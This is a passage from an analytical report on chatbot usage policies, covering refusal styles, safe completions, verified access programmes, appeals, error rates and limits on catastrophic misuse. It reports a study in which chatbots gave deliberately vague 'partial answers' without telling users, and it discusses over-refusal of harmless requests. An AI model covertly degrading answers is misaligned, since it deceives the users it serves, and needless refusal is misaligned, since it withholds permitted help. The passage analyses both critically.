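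Explaining a rule also gives people something to argue with. Someone who would have accepted a short "no" may look for an exception once they know the rule's purpose, and a detailed explanation can show a malicious user which part of the request to change. For the most dangerous subjects, a brief, general reason is probably better than a detailed one.

### Refuse less bluntly

People might be less inclined to fight a refusal, or to leave, if the chatbot still gave them something useful. In the main experiment on this, *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans each judged eight chatbot answers.

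The researchers gave each participant a question and a motive for asking it. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find ones that could offend a particular group. The chatbot then answered fully, answered partially, refused with a reason, refused but offered something related, or refused flatly. Participants rated the response on several seven-point scales, including how helpful and frustrating it was and whether they would use the chatbot again.

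Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer, but partial answers more than halved the negative reactions that flat refusals produced. Yet developers may be training their models to avoid partial answers. The nine models tested seldom gave them, and the software that scores answers during training often ranked them last.

However, the researchers defined a partial answer as one that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and the chatbot never told users it was holding anything back. Participants may have liked these answers partly because they did not notice the refusal. A user who later found out could reasonably feel deceived and might wonder which other answers were deliberately vague. People also cannot object to a decision they do not know about, which was the problem when OpenAI switched models without making it clear.

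User approval is also a bad guide to which rules are good. Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive. They reacted worse to a justified refusal in that role than to a mistaken refusal when playing an innocent user. A company that chose its rules by these ratings would refuse nobody. However, the participants were acting, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character.

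OpenAI's "safe completions", introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, are a more promising version of the same idea. Earlier training taught a model to answer a request if it seemed acceptable and refuse it otherwise. Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can without giving harmful details. This suits questions that a student and a criminal might ask in the same words, because the model does not have to guess who is asking.

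A safe completion can tell the user what it leaves out. For example, a chatbot could explain in general terms how a poison affects the body, then say that it will not discuss doses. In the study by Li and colleagues, 39% of refusals already included some safer alternative, and 55% at least offered one or suggested another topic.

Tone probably matters most for people in distress. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a chatbot that suddenly ends an emotional conversation can leave someone feeling rejected or ashamed, and less willing to seek help. They suggest that the chatbot explain the limit plainly, make clear that it is not the user's fault, and offer a few safe next steps. The paper is a viewpoint with no new data, but the worry is plausible. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm criticised the request as wrong, although these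 refusals were also the most sympathetic in the study.

None of this research measured whether people gave up, tried again or left. A company could find out by randomly varying how its model refuses the same kinds of borderline request, then recording what users do over the next few weeks.

### Open a lawful route

Some people who bypass a restriction have a good reason to want what it blocks. A security researcher may need to study malicious code, and an adult may want to write a sex scene. If the company gives them a permitted way to do these things, they gain less from breaking the rule, and the company can keep stricter limits for everyone else.

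Eligible users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Age checks serve a similar purpose for adult material, and OpenAI's postponed adult mode would have relied on them.

People who test chatbots' defences also need a permitted way to do it. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", which would cover the enthusiasts who thought they were doing a public service by exposing weaknesses. But it pays people who report certain flaws. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI described this scheme in detail, while Anthropic left out key terms of its own scheme.

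There is no published evidence that these programmes reduce circumvention. Louisiana's more private age check did little to stop people looking for a site without one, which suggests some caution. A lawful route has to be quick and trustworthy enough to compete with the unlawful one. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) warned that smaller chatbot firms get less scrutiny than OpenAI and may have less reason to protect the personal data that identity checks collect.

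Vetting also leads to mistakes, which can be serious. Suppose 10,000 people apply for fewer restrictions on biology questions, and ten of them intend harm. If the company turns away nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, it refuses about 500 honest applicants and admits one dangerous one. The 500 still have the same motive to go elsewhere, and the dangerous applicant now faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user.

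Vetting may also reject some kinds of honest applicants more than others. A university biologist can show a staff page, while a self-taught security researcher may have nothing comparable. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give anyone special access and roughly how many people have it, so the public cannot easily check how fairly companies choose. A company could reduce the danger of granting access by opening only the part of a subject that an applicant needs and by monitoring those accounts more closely.

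### Notice, appeals and error rates

Two of the three companies' pages describe a way to contest a penalty. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and includes a link to appeal an account restriction. OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not discuss appeals, though its other documents may.

These procedures mostly cover account penalties. When a model mistakenly refuses a question, the user can usually click a thumbs-down button, but this only sends feedback, and nobody is likely to reply with a decision. Refusals are far more common than bans, so users have no way to appeal most of the enforcement they experience.

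Since companies couldn't have a person review every disputed refusal, they could let users ask for a second automated review and explain what they are doing. People could then check a sample of the results.

The evidence that allowing appeals would improve compliance is weak, because the Facebook study of fair treatment found only a correlation. Appeals do correct some mistakes, which is worth doing whether or not compliance improves.

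Published error rates would help users and researchers judge whether a company wrongly penalizes people as often as they claim. Counts of bans or appeals aren't enough on their own. Suppose a company closes 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of the owners appeal, and it restores 400. It could report that it was wrong in 40% of appealed cases, or in 4% of all cases. Neither figure is the true error rate, because some wrongly banned people will not have appealed.

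A better method is to have independent reviewers judge a random sample of decisions. For refusals, the company would need to publish both the share of harmless requests it refused and the share of harmful requests it answered. Publishing only one would encourage the company to improve that figure at the expense of the other, since it could, for example, eliminate mistaken refusals by answering every request.

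Detailed error rates could also help attackers. If a table showed that a model answers 8% of dangerous requests in one subject and 1% in another, attackers would know where to start. Companies can avoid most of this risk by publishing only broad categories and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors. Wan and colleagues make a similar case about companies' measures against model theft, arguing that a useful level of disclosure is possible with little or no loss of security.

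### Rare catastrophic misuse

Getting more people to follow the rules, the focus so far, may be the wrong aim for the worst harms. If a chatbot could help one person kill thousands, it matters very little whether average compliance is 90% or 99%.

If one in ten million of ChatGPT's billion weekly users wanted to build a mass-casualty weapon, that would be 100 people. Clear reasons, polite refusals and fair appeals might persuade millions of other users to follow the policies without persuading any of these 100. The threat of a ban would do little to deter them either, since one useful answer might be enough and they could open another account.

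On this argument, companies need strong barriers around a small number of subjects, whatever users think of them. Anthropic bans work to make biological or chemical agents more lethal, easier to transmit or harder to detect, and its constitution makes refusing to help with mass-casualty weapons a firm rule rather than a matter of judgement. Some biologists will find these refusals excessive, and they may be right about their own requests, but a company can reasonably accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one disaster.

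The risk of catastrophe justifies strict limits on the few kinds of help that could lead to mass deaths, but not equal strictness about erotica, swearing or murder scenes, where a single failure does limited harm. A company that cites catastrophic risk to defend its whole policy will struggle to persuade people who have run into only its sillier refusals.

Strong barriers are also imperfect, and people can sometimes get similar help from an open-weight model. A barrier that stops 95 of the 100 still lets five through, so society also needs protections outside the chatbot, such as controls on who can buy dangerous materials.

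Ordinary users' opinion of the rules may still affect how well a barrier works. If 1% of ChatGPT's users were pushing against refusals, the company would have to find its 100 dangerous people among ten million novelists, hobbyists and annoyed customers. Fewer pointless refusals would mean fewer harmless people in that group. The interviews with enthusiasts also showed that they share what they discover, and a method published for fun could reach someone who means harm. People who respect a company's reasons for a restriction may be more willing to report a weakness privately. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, and they are a reason to improve the other rules, not to relax the strongest barriers.

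### Rules that depend on consent

A rule depends more on users' consent when the company can see and block less, and when people can more easily get the same thing elsewhere. The table applies this to five rules. Its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Rule | Can the company see or stop a breach? | What happens if users reject the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pass off AI-written work as your own | Rarely, because the breach happens elsewhere | The rule mostly fails unless a school or employer enforces it |
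| Have a qualified person check medical or legal advice before a client relies on it | Rarely, because the check happens inside another business | The rule depends on professional duties and the law |
| Do not train a substitute model on the outputs | Sometimes, from unusual patterns of use | Detection and lawsuits have to do most of the work |
| Do not generate explicit sexual content | Usually, because it appears in the conversation | Many people accept the limit, but others find a way round it or leave |
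| Do not seek help with mass-casualty weapons | Often, though a determined person will hide the purpose | The barrier has to hold anyway |

The first two rules depend almost entirely on other people's cooperation. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review certain legal, medical and financial advice before it reaches the person who might rely on it, but it can't observe whether the review happens. The reasons people are given and their professional habits matter most for compliance with these rules, and a stronger filter would achieve very little.

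The six proposals are most useful for rules on sexual content and violent fiction. The company can block the material, but adults can use other services and often have a reasonable case for wanting it. Pushing them towards a model with no safeguards may leave them, and perhaps others, less safe than a well-run adult mode would.

Usage policies tend to mix rules meant to prevent a catastrophe with rules that reflect a company's choice about what kind of service to run. Anthropic puts erotic chats and biological weapons under the same heading, "Universal Usage Standards", and OpenAI lists weapons and real-money gambling together under "Protect people". A reader cannot tell from either list which rules are which. Presenting both kinds as equals risks letting an unpopular rule discredit a vital one, as Nadler's experiments suggest could happen. Companies could separate the two, explain that the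 first kind is not negotiable, and say who can get an exception to the second and how.
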